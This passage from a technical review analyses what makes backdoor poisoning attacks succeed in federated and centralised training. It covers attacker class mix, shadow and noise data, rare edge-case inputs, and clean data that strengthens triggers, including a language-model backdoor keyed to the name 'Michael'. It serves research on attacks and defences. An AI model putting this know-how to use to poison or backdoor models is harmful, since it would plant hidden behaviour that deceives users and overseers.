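### Suppressed or forgotten?

Zawad and colleagues suggest that an unusual class mix weakens a backdoor because a client with skewed data learns the ordinary features of that data too strongly. In the digit example, a client with only 3s and 8s would become very good at recognizing curves. These features would then suppress the trigger, which in the extreme case becomes noise by comparison.

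In their experiment on timing, malicious clients always used the same number of poisoned examples but placed them early, in the middle, late, or evenly throughout local training. On FEMNIST, the ASR was highest with late placement. Across levels of heterogeneity, late poisoning also held up better than evenly spread poisoning, and its advantage grew as the HI rose.

The result fits forgetting better than suppression. In forgetting, the client learns the trigger, and the ordinary examples that follow partly erase it. In suppression, strong ordinary features keep the model from learning the trigger, so the order of the examples shouldn't matter so much, because the client's data are equally skewed either way. Zawad and colleagues also mention forgetting. But the test doesn't rule out suppression, since a model tends to retain what it was trained on last, and late poisoning could compensate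 for a trigger that was hard to learn.

The forgetting also seems to happen mostly within a client's own training. The ASR hardly changed whether the attackers were active in earlier or later rounds. But half of the clients were malicious, so honest clients may have had little chance to erase the backdoor between rounds.

Another difficulty with the explanation is that the malicious data distribution describes the attacker's examples before it changes any labels. Suppose the attacker has a balanced set of ten digits, puts the patch on a random half and relabels that half as 7. Its training data now contain 55% sevens and 5% of every other digit, so the chi-squared distance between its labels and a balanced global mix rises from 0 to 2.25. Every attacker in these experiments therefore trains on data heavily skewed towards the target class. If skewed labels were enough to suppress a trigger,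 the best-matched attacker's trigger would be suppressed too. The explanation has to rely on a skew in the ordinary content of the images, which chi-squared distance captures only through their original labels.

### Missing classes as a rival explanation

Changing the class mix also changes which kinds of example the attacker can poison. *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a trigger works only on the classes the attacker trained with, even when nothing suppresses it.

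A simple calculation shows how closely this would imitate an effect of distance. Suppose there are ten balanced digits, and the trigger works on 95% of images from source classes that the attacker had and on 40% of images from the others. An attacker with equal amounts of $c$ source classes and no sevens then has

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{95c + 40(9-c)}{9}\ \%, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{10}{c} - 1$$

With nine source classes, the distance is 0.11 and the ASR is 95%. With five, the distance is 1 and the ASR is 71%, and with two, the distance is 4 and the ASR is 52%. Across these attackers, the ASR falls as the distance grows, although the trigger works equally well on every class the attacker had.

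The printed figures allow a rough test of whether missing classes alone explain the low ASR. The minimum distance derived earlier implies that an attacker at distance $\chi^2$ has classes that cover at least $1/(1+\chi^2)$ of the global data. At a distance of 0.5, this is two thirds, so an attacker on CIFAR-10 has at least seven of the ten classes, and at least six of these are source classes. If the trigger worked on 84% of images from these six and never on the other three, the ASR would be 56%. The appendix reports 33%, so the trigger must also have become weaker on classes that the attacker had.

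But the figure in the main text leads to the opposite conclusion. At a distance of 0.8, an attacker in a ten-class task must have at least six classes, at least five of them source classes. If the trigger worked on 80% of the images from those five classes and on no others, the ASR would be 44%, close to the reported 46%. The comparison is loose because the 46% is an average over datasets with different numbers of classes. But whether missing classes can explain the whole effect depends on which of the paper's numbers is right.

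A cleaner test would compare attackers at similar distances who have different sets of classes. For example, one attacker could have five digits at 18% each and the other five at 2% each, for a distance of 0.64, while another could have equal amounts of six digits and none of the remaining four, for a distance of 0.67. Their ASRs should be about the same if distance matters, but the first attacker's should be higher if missing classes matter. Zawad and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the ASR for each source class, which would be even simpler to provide.

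On Sent140, every class is present at most distances, but the number of useful examples still varies. If the global mix is balanced and the target class is positive, an attacker with 85% positive tweets and one with 15% are both at a chi-squared distance of 0.49 from the global mix. If each poisons a random half of its 131 tweets, the first changes the labels of about 10 tweets and the second changes about 56. The distance doesn't distinguish these two attackers, and the paper doesn't report which class its malicious mixes favored.

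The number of target-class examples the attacker has may also matter, depending on the attack. *SPA* identifies their scarcity as the main difficulty that heterogeneous data create for an attacker. Mei and colleagues don't restrict their choice of target class because their attack doesn't use data from it. A study that varies the class mix would ideally keep the numbers of source-class and target-class examples constant and vary only the remaining classes.

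### The attacker's data as part of the global data

With half of the clients malicious, the attacker's data are also a large part of the global distribution. If malicious clients hold a share $m$ of all data with class mix $q$, and honest clients hold the rest with mix $b$, the global mix is

$$p = (1-m)\,b + m\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q - p = (1-m)(q-b)$$

Suppose the honest clients' digits are balanced, while the malicious clients hold only five of the digits, in equal amounts. If malicious clients hold half of the data, each of those five digits makes up 15% of the global data and each of the other five makes up 5%. The attacker's distance is then 0.33 from the global mix and 1 from the honest clients' mix. If malicious clients held only a tenth of the data, the distance from the global mix would be 0.82.

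Zawad and colleagues define the distance relative to "the training dataset" and don't specify whether this includes the malicious clients' data. Either way, changing the attacker's mix changes what the global model learns. In the example, the model trains on three times as many images of some digits as of others. It may learn the rare digits badly, which could make it easier or harder to get them classified as 7s. The overall training data therefore varied in the experiment with 25 distributions, even though the honest clients' data stayed the same.

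Real attackers would rarely control half of the clients. Mei and colleagues assume 10%, as does the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. At 10%, the attacker's class mix barely changes the global mix, which removes this complication. But each malicious update is then averaged with nine honest ones instead of one, which dilutes the backdoor, and we can't tell from the results at 50% whether the class mix would matter more or less.

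### When only the honest clients' data differ

If heterogeneity weakens backdoors because honest clients overfit and drown out the trigger, it should do so even when the attacker has good data. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2021) reports an experiment that tests this, although it wasn't designed to. One of the ten clients is malicious and always has 1,000 images drawn at random from the full training set, so its class mix almost matches the global one. It puts a plus sign on all of its images and relabels them as the target class. The dataset is split more unevenly among the clients as the Dirichlet parameter falls.

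| Dirichlet parameter | Backdoor accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 64.3% ± 5.1 | 89.7% ± 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 69.8% ± 2.6 | 90.4% ± 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 77.3% ± 2.8 | 91.5% ± 0.7 |

Backdoor accuracy is essentially the ASR, and the margins are standard deviations over five runs. Backdoor accuracy rose with heterogeneity on both datasets. The increase from the first row to the last is about five standard errors on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and four on CIFAR-10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase on CIFAR-10 is small because the attack already worked on nine images in ten.

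This is the opposite of the trend that Zawad and colleagues found. The obvious difference is that the attacker's own data didn't get worse here. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) suggests why the attack might even get easier. When honest clients' data differ, their updates point in different directions, while coordinated malicious clients can send updates that all point the same way, so the paper's attack needs fewer malicious clients. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu used only one malicious client, so there was no group to coordinate, but scattered honest updates could also cancel each other out and give a single malicious update more influence.

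Their standard deviations also help make up for the missing error estimates in Zawad and colleagues' study. Repeated runs differed by a few percentage points. If the same is true in that study, chance could produce many small differences among its 25 distributions, but not a fall from 84% to 33%. On Fashion-MNIST, the spread between runs was no wider at high heterogeneity than at low, so the wider spread that Zawad and colleagues saw at a high HI probably came from the ten malicious mixes rather than noisier training.

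Heterogeneity may therefore have two opposing effects, with differences among honest clients making a backdoor easier to plant and gaps in the attacker's data making it harder. The results of Mei and colleagues fit this reading fairly well. They simulated 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients in each round, and used the same HI. For two existing attacks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, the ASR again fell as the HI rose. When they gave the attacker generated images to fill in its missing classes, the ASR stayed stable across levels of heterogeneity, and at the extreme levels it was 20–60% higher than without those images. In a modified attack that also used generated images but affected only certain source classes, the ASR rose with heterogeneity.

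This is the closest follow-up to the original experiments, because it compares two attackers with different data at the same HI. But it doesn't show whether the class proportions matter, because the generated images both fill in missing classes and bring the proportions closer to the global ones. The attacker also has to interfere with training in earlier rounds to produce these images, so the data aren't the only difference between the two attackers. Mei and colleagues attribute the falling ASR to missing classes and to overfitting by honest clients, but the table above is evidence against the second cause.

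With two opposing effects, studies that divide the whole dataset again could find almost anything, and they do:

- *FLIP* (2022), a paper on a defence, reports undefended attacks on MNIST. The ASR rose from 76% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2 to 93% at 2.0, so heterogeneity hurt the attacker. Most of the increase came in the last step, and between 0.4 and 1.0 the ASR stayed at 80–82%.
- *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) compares IID data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The average ASR over ten target classes was 4.86% higher with heterogeneous data.
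- *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) gives each client three or seven of the ten MNIST digits, which corresponds to an HI of 0.78 or 0.33. The attack took fewer rounds to succeed with three digits per client, although ordinary training took more.

These studies use different triggers, numbers of attackers and measures of success, so the attacker's class mix is only one possible reason for their disagreement. To separate its effect from that of differences among honest clients, a researcher would need to test well-matched and skewed attackers with both similar and dissimilar honest clients while keeping everything else the same, which none of these studies does.

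### No direct replication, and one experiment with different images

No later federated study appears to have repeated the experiment with 25 class mixes, or to have varied the attacker's class proportions in any other way while honest clients' data stayed fixed. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) varies the amount of the attacker's data instead. Its honest clients have 500 CIFAR-10 images each, and its attacker has 100, 300, 500 or 700, which it uses to predict how the honest clients' updates will affect the backdoor. More images made the backdoor more robust, but 100 were enough for a strong attack. When the attacker used random noise in place of other clients' data, the predictions weren't good enough. *FedGrad* (2023) varies heterogeneity on CIFAR-10 but reports the ASR only with its defence in place, where the ASR is about 5% at every level of heterogeneity.

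Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BAGEL*, held the honest clients' data constant and changed the attacker's images instead of its class proportions. This is useful because the explanation by Zawad and colleagues concerns features, while chi-squared distance is computed from class proportions, which can be the same for two attackers with very different images.

Clients jointly train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, without labels. They teach it to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Other people later build classifiers on top of the encoder. The attacker trains the encoder to give any image containing the trigger the same features as a reference picture from the target class, such as a truck, so that these classifiers inherit the backdoor. Each round includes three malicious and seven honest clients.

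The honest clients always train on CIFAR-10, while the malicious clients use one of three other datasets. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for three later classification tasks when all attackers share the same targets.

| Malicious clients' dataset | Training images | ASR, house numbers | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 19,635 | 86.3% | 46.7% | 87.6% |
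| STL10 | 105,000 | 90.5% | 52.2% | 94.1% |
| ImageNet32 | 1,281,167 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 95.0% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet32 works best because a dataset that large is more likely to contain images like those of the honest clients. That may be right, but it doesn't easily explain the STL10 result. STL10 has trucks, birds and cats, as CIFAR-10 does, yet it was only about five points better than Animals on the CIFAR-10 task. ImageNet32 has a thousand classes and twelve times as many images as STL10, so the variety or number of its images could explain its advantage equally well.

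The attacker also didn't need images that resemble those of the later task. None of its datasets consists of house numbers, but the backdoor worked on at least 86% of house-number images. Part of this is not due to the attack, since classifiers in a related test without any attacker assigned 31–36% of triggered house numbers to the target class. The choice of dataset made a large difference only on CIFAR-10 images, which the honest clients train on. In another experiment where all clients used STL10, the ASR on the CIFAR-10 task was 93% with IID data. One possible reason is that honest clients keep correcting the encoder on the kind of image they hold, so the backdoor fades on those images unless the attacker trains on something sufficiently similar or varied.

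## Centralised experiments with poison from few classes or another domain

In federated experiments, the attacker's class mix can affect the malicious client's own training, the averaging with honest updates and the honest training that follows. Centralised training has one model, one dataset and no averaging, so if an experimenter fixes the number of poisoned examples and changes only where they come from, a change in ASR must come from how the model learns the trigger. The drawback is that the poison shares training batches with clean examples of every class, while a malicious client trains only on its own data.

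### An attacker who supplies part of the training set

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, study a victim who collects training images from several sources, some of them malicious. The attacker can alter only the images it supplies. It knows the names of the classes, but not the model, the training settings or the rest of the data. The paper limits the attacker's images in three ways:

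- *Number*: they are a random sample of the victim's distribution, but there are few of them.
- *Class*: they come from only some of the victim's classes.
- *Domain*: they come from somewhere else, such as cars from the photo collection ImageNet when the victim's cars come from CIFAR-10.

In their preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues trained the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 for 70 passes and averaged five runs. They compared three triggers: a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, a "blended" trigger (a second picture laid faintly over the whole image) and a pattern optimised on a clean model trained on the full training set. A real attacker in this setting couldn't train such a model, so the optimised pattern serves only as a comparison. In the class tests, the attacker poisoned 1,000 images, or 2% of the training set. In the domain tests, the attacker poisoned 500 images with the optimised pattern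 and 1,000 with each of the other triggers.

Li and colleagues note that a federated attacker has more power than the one they study, because it also controls its clients' training and can adjust its strategy from round to round. They add that, to their knowledge, federated attacks had mainly dealt with the number limit. They overlook the class mixes that Zawad and colleagues had tested two years earlier.

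### Fewer classes and foreign images

The ASR fell when the attacker had fewer images, fewer classes or a smaller share of images from the victim's domain. The number of poisoned images can't explain the drop in the class tests, because the attacker poisoned 1,000 images each time. However, these tests removed whole classes and didn't vary the proportions of the rest, so they provide little evidence about an attacker that has every class but in the wrong proportions.

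The CIFAR-10 results appear only in graphs, but Li and colleagues report numerical values for a smaller dataset of aerial photographs showing 21 kinds of land use. The attacker poisoned 5% of the 1,050 training images, and the target class was farmland.

| Trigger | ASR, poison from a random sample of all images | ASR, poison from one class |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.6% | 69.2% |
| Blended | 79.8% | 32.9% |

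The attacker in the last column had images from only one of the twenty source classes. Even if its trigger worked on every test image from that class, it must also have worked on about 68% of images from the other nineteen classes for the patch trigger and 29% for the blended trigger, assuming equal class sizes. Mei and colleagues' suggestion that a trigger works only on the classes the attacker trained with is therefore too strict here. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) had already described this kind of transfer as "collateral damage", because an attacker who wants to affect only one source class may not want the trigger to work on others.

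These numbers may not carry over to larger datasets. Five percent of 1,050 is about 52 images, and an average class had only 50, so the attacker used practically a whole class. The paper's general training formula keeps the clean originals in the training set, but its account of this test doesn't mention them. If the poisoned images replaced the originals, the model was trained on almost no clean examples of that class.

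The ASR was lowest when the attacker's only class was the target class, because the model can classify those images correctly without the trigger. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another. The training images included patched pictures resembling Egyptian cats, the target class, but no patched Chihuahuas, the source class. The ASR with the patch alone was only 2–19%.

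More surprisingly, the domain tests found that poison taken entirely from ImageNet, with none from the victim's data, gave a consistently higher ASR than poison from a single CIFAR-10 class at the same rate of 2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since a thousand ImageNet photos show more varied things than a thousand CIFAR-10 cars. That seems plausible, but the two sets of poison differ in both the source of their images and the number of kinds of object shown. Testing poison from a single ImageNet class would help separate these two effects.

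If diversity is the reason, an attacker with no reference could do reasonably well with a broad collection of the "wrong" images. Chi-squared distance wouldn't reflect this because it can't account for objects outside the victim's classes. *Diversity Matters* (2026) proposes a way to select varied examples for poisoning, but its attacker selects from the victim's entire clean training set and so already has a reference.

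### The case for feature entanglement

Li and colleagues explain their results by *feature entanglement*, meaning that the model uses both the trigger and the ordinary content of the poisoned images to reach the target class. If all the poisoned images show cars, the model partly learns to associate cars with the target class. An image of a dog with the trigger then has only some of the features that the model associates with that class.

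They support this with three observations. First, the patch and the blended trigger worked about equally well for an unrestricted attacker, but the patch did much better under the limits. This might be because the blended trigger is an ordinary picture, which a model could more easily confuse with image content. It could also be partly because the blended trigger covers the entire image faintly, while the patch completely replaces four pixels.

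Second, with 1,000 poisoned images in each case, the ASR was highest for a random sample, lower for one source class and lowest for the target class. Entanglement predicts this order, because only the random sample has the same ordinary content as the test images. But entanglement is meant to explain this result, so the result adds little independent support for it.

The third observation is that heat maps of the image regions that influence the model's decision differed substantially between images with the same trigger. If the model relied on the trigger alone, the maps should highlight the patch every time, so the differences suggest that image content also matters, but Li and colleagues don't measure how much.

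An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. Li and colleagues added faint noise to the poisoned images to hide their ordinary content from a pretrained model, and left the trigger unchanged. In the best version on the aerial photographs, the ASR with poison from one class rose from 69% to 84% for the patch and from 33% to 53% for the blended trigger. But the noise also helped when the poison came from all classes, raising the ASR from 92% to 95% for the patch and from 80% to 90% for the blended trigger. For the patch, it removed a little under half of the failures in both cases. Ordinary content therefore seems to compete with the trigger even without a mismatch, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding this content repairs the mismatch in particular.

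The paper also presents two new triggers, designed with a public model trained on images and captions. They mostly outperformed the patch and blended triggers.

### A toy model of trigger learning

A small linear model, not taken from the literature, illustrates why the number of classes could matter. Each poisoned image has two features of equal size, one for its class and one for the trigger. The model computes an image's score for the target class by adding the weights of its features. The weights start at zero, and the model trains by gradient descent on poisoned images from $c$ classes to give each one a score of 1.

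Every poisoned image changes the trigger weight $v$, but only images of class $j$ change the class weight $w_j$. Each image also changes its two weights by the same amount. The trigger weight is therefore always the sum of the class weights. Once the model fits the data, $w_j + v = 1$ for every class, so all class weights are equal and

$$v = c\,w_j = c\,(1-v) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{c}{c+1}$$

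The trigger contributes 1/2 of the score if the attacker has one class, 2/3 with two and 10/11 with ten. An image from a class the attacker didn't have gets only the trigger's part of the score. If the model chooses the target class only when the score is at least, say, 0.6, a trigger learned from one class fails on other classes, but one learned from two works.

In the fully trained model, only the number of classes in the attacker's data matters. An attacker with 90% threes and 10% eights gets the same two thirds as one with equal amounts, although the first mix has a chi-squared distance of 7.2 from a balanced set of ten digits and the second has a distance of 4. Proportions matter only if training stops before the model has fitted the rare class. This may well happen when a client makes only one pass over its data per round.

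The trigger's share of the score also depends on the trigger's size. If the trigger feature is $s$ times as large as a class feature, the share is $cs^2/(cs^2+1)$. For $s^2 = 0.1$, that is 9% with one class and 50% with ten. A faint trigger is therefore at a greater disadvantage when the attacker has few classes.

The linear model's most important omission is clean data. Adding clean images of the attacker's classes, which should score 0 for the target class, pushes the class weights back to zero, so the trigger weight must rise to 1 even if all the poison comes from one class. The model then predicts perfect transfer, but in the CIFAR-10 tests the ASR fell when the poison came from fewer classes, despite thousands of clean images of every class.

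A real network can learn the combination of a car and a patch as a single feature, which our toy model can't represent. The toy model also gives each class a separate feature, while real classes share many. If all the poisoned digits have similar strokes, those strokes appear in the poisoned data as often as the trigger does, and adding classes helps less.

Real networks also learn new features during training. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear model with a single neuron that also has a quadratic term. When a share $\pi$ of one class is poisoned, the trigger strength required for a given ASR is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ for the linear model, but only to $\pi^{-1/4}$ for the neuron if its quadratic term has adapted to the trigger. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must then be ten times as strong for the linear model, but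 only 3.2 times as strong for the neuron. A linear model can therefore underestimate how easily a network learns a weak trigger. The analysis covers two classes with all the poison from the only source class, so it doesn't address transfer to other classes.

### Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested how clean examples affect a trigger learned from a few classes. They trained a small network on all ten MNIST digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 patched digits from 0 to 4, all labeled 7, and 2,000 correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Half of the unpoisoned digits had a patch in a different corner, so the network couldn't treat every patch as a sign of a 7.

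The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, it fell to 6.2%. The backdoor transferred better with the clean 0s to 4s even though the network trained less on the poison. Each run had 1,500 training steps, so with 9,000 clean digits added, the network trained on each poisoned digit about 8 times instead of 38.

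Without clean data, our toy model would attribute 5/6 of the score to the trigger, which is far too much to match the 9.8% success rate. The patch's small size and the strokes that digits share could both explain the difference. But the model correctly predicts the effect of including clean digits from the poisoned classes.

Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a regression model that has one feature for the whole task and one for the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the attacker's behaviour that the trigger alone brings about is

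$$L = \frac{1}{1 + B/n_p + B/(A + q\,n_c)}$$

where $q$ is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger and the behaviour, and 0 if they are unrelated. $A$ and $B$ describe how strongly the training penalty resists using the task feature and the trigger feature, counted in examples. With their illustrative values of $A=50$ and $B=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give an $L$ of 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while unrelated ones leave it at 3%.

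Their experiments with language models followed the same pattern. In one, the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German, and the trigger was the name Michael in the prompt. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones without the name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the rate was 0%.

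Dilution has a limit, however. With only 50 poisoned digits, the success rate on the other digits fell from 13.0% to 9.3% when the number of clean digits rose from 5,000 to 9,000. With 9,000 clean digits, there was on average less than one poisoned digit for every two training batches.

The result complicates the link between ASR and chi-squared distance. If the digits are evenly spread within each group, the three fine-tuning sets had distances of 0.68, 0.44 and 1.29 from a balanced mix, with success rates of 9.8%, 60.5% and 6.2%. Success falls with distance, as Zawad and colleagues found, but the changes in success are out of proportion to the changes in distance. Moving 0.24 closer raised the success rate by 51 points, while moving 0.61 further away lowered it by fewer than four. Whether the clean digits were of the same kinds as the poisoned ones mattered more than distance.

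### Telling entanglement and suppression apart

Zawad and colleagues proposed that strong ordinary features suppress the trigger in skewed data. If so, the model hardly learns the trigger, and the backdoor should work poorly on every class, including those the attacker had. If the trigger is instead entangled with the content of the attacker's images, the model learns the two together, and the backdoor should work well on the attacker's classes and poorly on others.

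Reporting the ASR separately for the two groups of classes isn't a sufficient test, as the results of Clarke and colleagues show. The table gives the share of test digits that their network classified as 7.

| Fine-tuning data | 0–4, patch | 0–4, no patch | 5, 6, 8, 9, patch | 5, 6, 8, 9, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without clean 0–4 | almost all | 83.5% | 9.8% | almost none |
| With 9,000 clean 0–4 | almost all | almost none | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

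The result in the first row is closer to suppression, although an ASR close to 100% on the poisoned kinds of digit and 9.8% on the others looks like clear entanglement. The network classified most of the 0s to 4s as 7s even without a patch. Adding the patch raised that rate by at most 17 percentage points on these digits and about 10 on the others, so the network had hardly learned the patch and relied mostly on the digits' ordinary features.

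The second row does look like entanglement, because the patch now determines the answer on the poisoned digit classes but works only three times in five on the others. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires the success rate with and without the trigger on both groups of classes. Under suppression, the trigger should make little difference on either group, while under entanglement it should make a large difference on the poisoned classes and a smaller one on the others.

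Another test is to give the attacker more clean images of its own classes. If ordinary features suppress the trigger, these images should strengthen those features further and weaken the trigger. If the problem is that the model can't separate the trigger from the content, they should help the attack. They did help on MNIST, which is evidence against a simple form of suppression, at least in centralised training.

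It doesn't settle what happened in the federated experiments. The malicious clients of Zawad and colleagues poisoned only half of each batch, so they normally had clean images of their own classes, and a lack of such images probably doesn't explain their low ASR. Their training was also much shorter. A client with 250 CIFAR-10 images and batches of 32 takes about eight steps per round, compared with 1,500 in the MNIST experiment. A federated study could take the four measurements on the malicious client's model before averaging and on the global model afterwards. If the trigger already makes little difference before averaging, the client never learned it well or forgot it during its own training. If the difference disappears only in the global model, the honest updates diluted the backdoor, and neither entanglement nor suppression in the client's own training would be the main cause.

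## Experiments with unrelated, rare and generated data

Most of the attackers discussed so far had some task data, and its class mix differed from the global one to varying degrees. Other attackers have no task data, or pick inputs that hardly anyone else has, and their backdoors can still work. Others generate the data they lack.

### Traffic signs and noise in place of photographs

*DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker that runs fake clients on emulated devices. They can make up a fifth of all clients, but they have no data for the task because no real users are behind them. The attacker controls only its own clients' training and doesn't see the honest clients' data or updates. It trains on a *shadow dataset*, data from outside the task, such as pictures collected from the web.

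Their first experiment involves no federated learning. They fine-tune a clean model on the shadow dataset to make it choose the target class when an image contains the trigger and otherwise give the same output as before. The models classify CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) or German traffic signs. Each of these datasets also serves as a shadow dataset, along with three sets of random pixels. The table shows the ASR.

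| Shadow dataset | CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-100 model | Traffic-sign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 99.81% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 98.36% | 96.72% | 99.35% |
| Uniform noise | 93.19% | 95.45% | 97.99% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 79.63% | 75.25% | 83.54% |

The CIFAR-10 model classified about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly, whichever shadow dataset the attacker used. The success rates include test images that already belong to the target class, but excluding them would change the rates little. If a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are in that class, the 79.63% success rate would fall to about 77%.

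Li, Wan and colleagues suspect that the narrower Gaussian noise did worst because its images are less varied. A rough calculation supports this. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and most draws from the wide Gaussian fall outside that range. If the program sets those draws to the nearest limit, the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.43 for the wide Gaussian, 0.29 for uniform noise and 0.20 for the narrow Gaussian, and the ASR follows the same order for all three models. If the program redraws them instead, the wide Gaussian is no more varied than uniform noise, and its higher ASR needs another explanation. Li, Wan and colleagues don't specify which method they used.

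### Why the class mix can drop out

The attacker's traffic signs are very different from a dataset of cats and trucks, so these results seem to contradict the link between ASR and chi-squared distance that Zawad and colleagues found. The discrepancy may arise because the two experiments give the model different targets for the unmodified images.

Suppose the model currently assigns probabilities $r$ to the classes, and the training target is a list of probabilities $t$. With cross-entropy loss, a small training step pushes the model's class scores in the direction

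$$t - r$$

An ordinary label puts all the probability in $t$ on one class. For example, if the model gives a digit a 0.9 probability of being an 8 and 0.1 of being a 3, training on the label 8 raises the score for 8 and lowers the score for 3, each in proportion to 0.1. A client that has only 3s and 8s keeps pushing its model towards those digits, which can distort it.

In *DarkFed*, $t$ is the clean model's own output. At the start of fine-tuning, $r$ equals $t$, so the unmodified images don't change the model, whatever they show and in whatever proportions. They have an effect only after training on the trigger has changed the model's outputs for them, when they move those outputs back toward $t$. The chi-squared distance isn't defined here, because a traffic sign belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

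Feature entanglement is still possible because the images with the trigger have an ordinary target. The model could learn to associate round signs, as well as the trigger, with the target class. The unmodified signs make this less likely because the model has to keep its old outputs for them, so it can't rely on the sign alone. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect on MNIST, where adding clean digits from the poisoned classes made the trigger work much better on other digits.

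The table is limited evidence that matching data are unnecessary. The real datasets all score between 99.8% and 100%, which leaves no room for matching data to show an advantage. The scores also come from a single model before any averaging, so no honest updates have diluted the trigger.

A more direct test would repeat the experiment with 25 class mixes, but train on the attackers' clean images with the current global model's outputs as targets instead of the labels. If the ASR no longer depended on the mix, the labels on the clean images probably caused the original effect. *DarkFed* doesn't compare the two kinds of target.

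### Unrelated data in federated training

Li, Wan and colleagues then attacked a federated system with 100 clients, 20 of them fake. The server picked 20 clients per round, and training started from a model already close to convergence. With traffic signs as the shadow dataset and plain averaging on the server, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.18%. Two attacks that used real CIFAR-10 data did about as well. Model replacement, which scales up the malicious update, reached 99.16%, and the more recent 3DFed reached 99.85%. When the fake clients trained on the wide Gaussian noise, the ASR was close to 90%.

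Unrelated data can therefore survive averaging, at least under these conditions. But the runs don't isolate the effect of the data, because the fake clients' training also includes terms that make their updates resemble honest ones. The fake clients make many passes over their data in each round, whereas those of Zawad and colleagues made one. Starting near convergence also helps the attacker, because honest updates are small by then. It is unclear from the experiment's description whether the honest clients' data were IID.

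In the encoder experiment by Huang and colleagues, unrelated pictures of animals gave only about half the ASR on CIFAR-10 images that ImageNet32 did, so the success of traffic signs in *DarkFed* may not carry over to every kind of model.

In another comparison in *DarkFed*, the number of attackers mattered far more than their data. The paper tests model replacement and 3DFed, both with real task data, against norm clipping, a simple defence in which the server limits the size of each update. With 20% of clients malicious, the ASR was 97.93% for model replacement and 98.71% for 3DFed. With 1%, it was 0.53% and 0.52%. In a system like the one above, 1% is a single client, which misses four rounds in five and contributes one update in a hundred. Li, Wan and colleagues think the honest updates outweigh the backdoor.

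The two lowest figures are a little odd, because a CIFAR-10 model without any backdoor scores 8.77% in the same paper by correctly recognizing test images from the target class. A score of 0.5% is plausible only if the calculation leaves those images out. The paper therefore probably uses two definitions of the score, but the attack failed under either one.

This comparison limits the claim that the class mix is a "dominant factor". Both attacks had suitable data, and both failed when there were too few attackers. Zawad and colleagues made half of the clients malicious by default, so attackers had plenty of influence in most of their results. *DarkFed* doesn't test its own method at 1% either. The lowest proportion it reports is 5%, where the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 95.85% with a different defence.

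### Inputs that other clients hardly have

In *Attack of the Tails*, the attacker chooses inputs precisely because they are unusual. The paper calls a set of examples a *p-edge-case set* if

$$P_X(x) \le p$$

for every input $x$ in the set, where $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs and $p$ is small but above zero. It excludes inputs with a probability of zero because they are easier to detect. The attacker adds no trigger to these inputs. It only gives them a wrong label, and the rare input itself later sets off the backdoor.

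| Task | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | sevens from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | people in traditional Cretan costume | an unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative |
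| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | sentences about Athens | a negative word |

Such an attacker's data is very far from the global distribution by the usual measure, chi-squared distance. If Southwest planes count as their own class, with 0.1% of the global data and half of the attacker's, that class alone adds $(0.5-0.001)^2/0.001$, or about 249, to the distance. The largest possible distance with ten balanced classes is 9.

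The paper tests whether rarity itself helps the attack by giving the attacker 100%, 50% or 10% of the unusual inputs and giving honest clients the rest, with correct labels. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of these inputs, although it was still fairly strong when the attacker held 50%. The paper's explanation is that honest clients "erase" the backdoor when they train on the same inputs with the right labels. If they have no such inputs, few honest updates counteract it.

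A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model can't tell one Southwest plane from another. The attacker trains on $a$ of them with the label "truck", while honest clients train on $h$ of them with the label "airplane". The truck probability that minimises the average cross-entropy loss is

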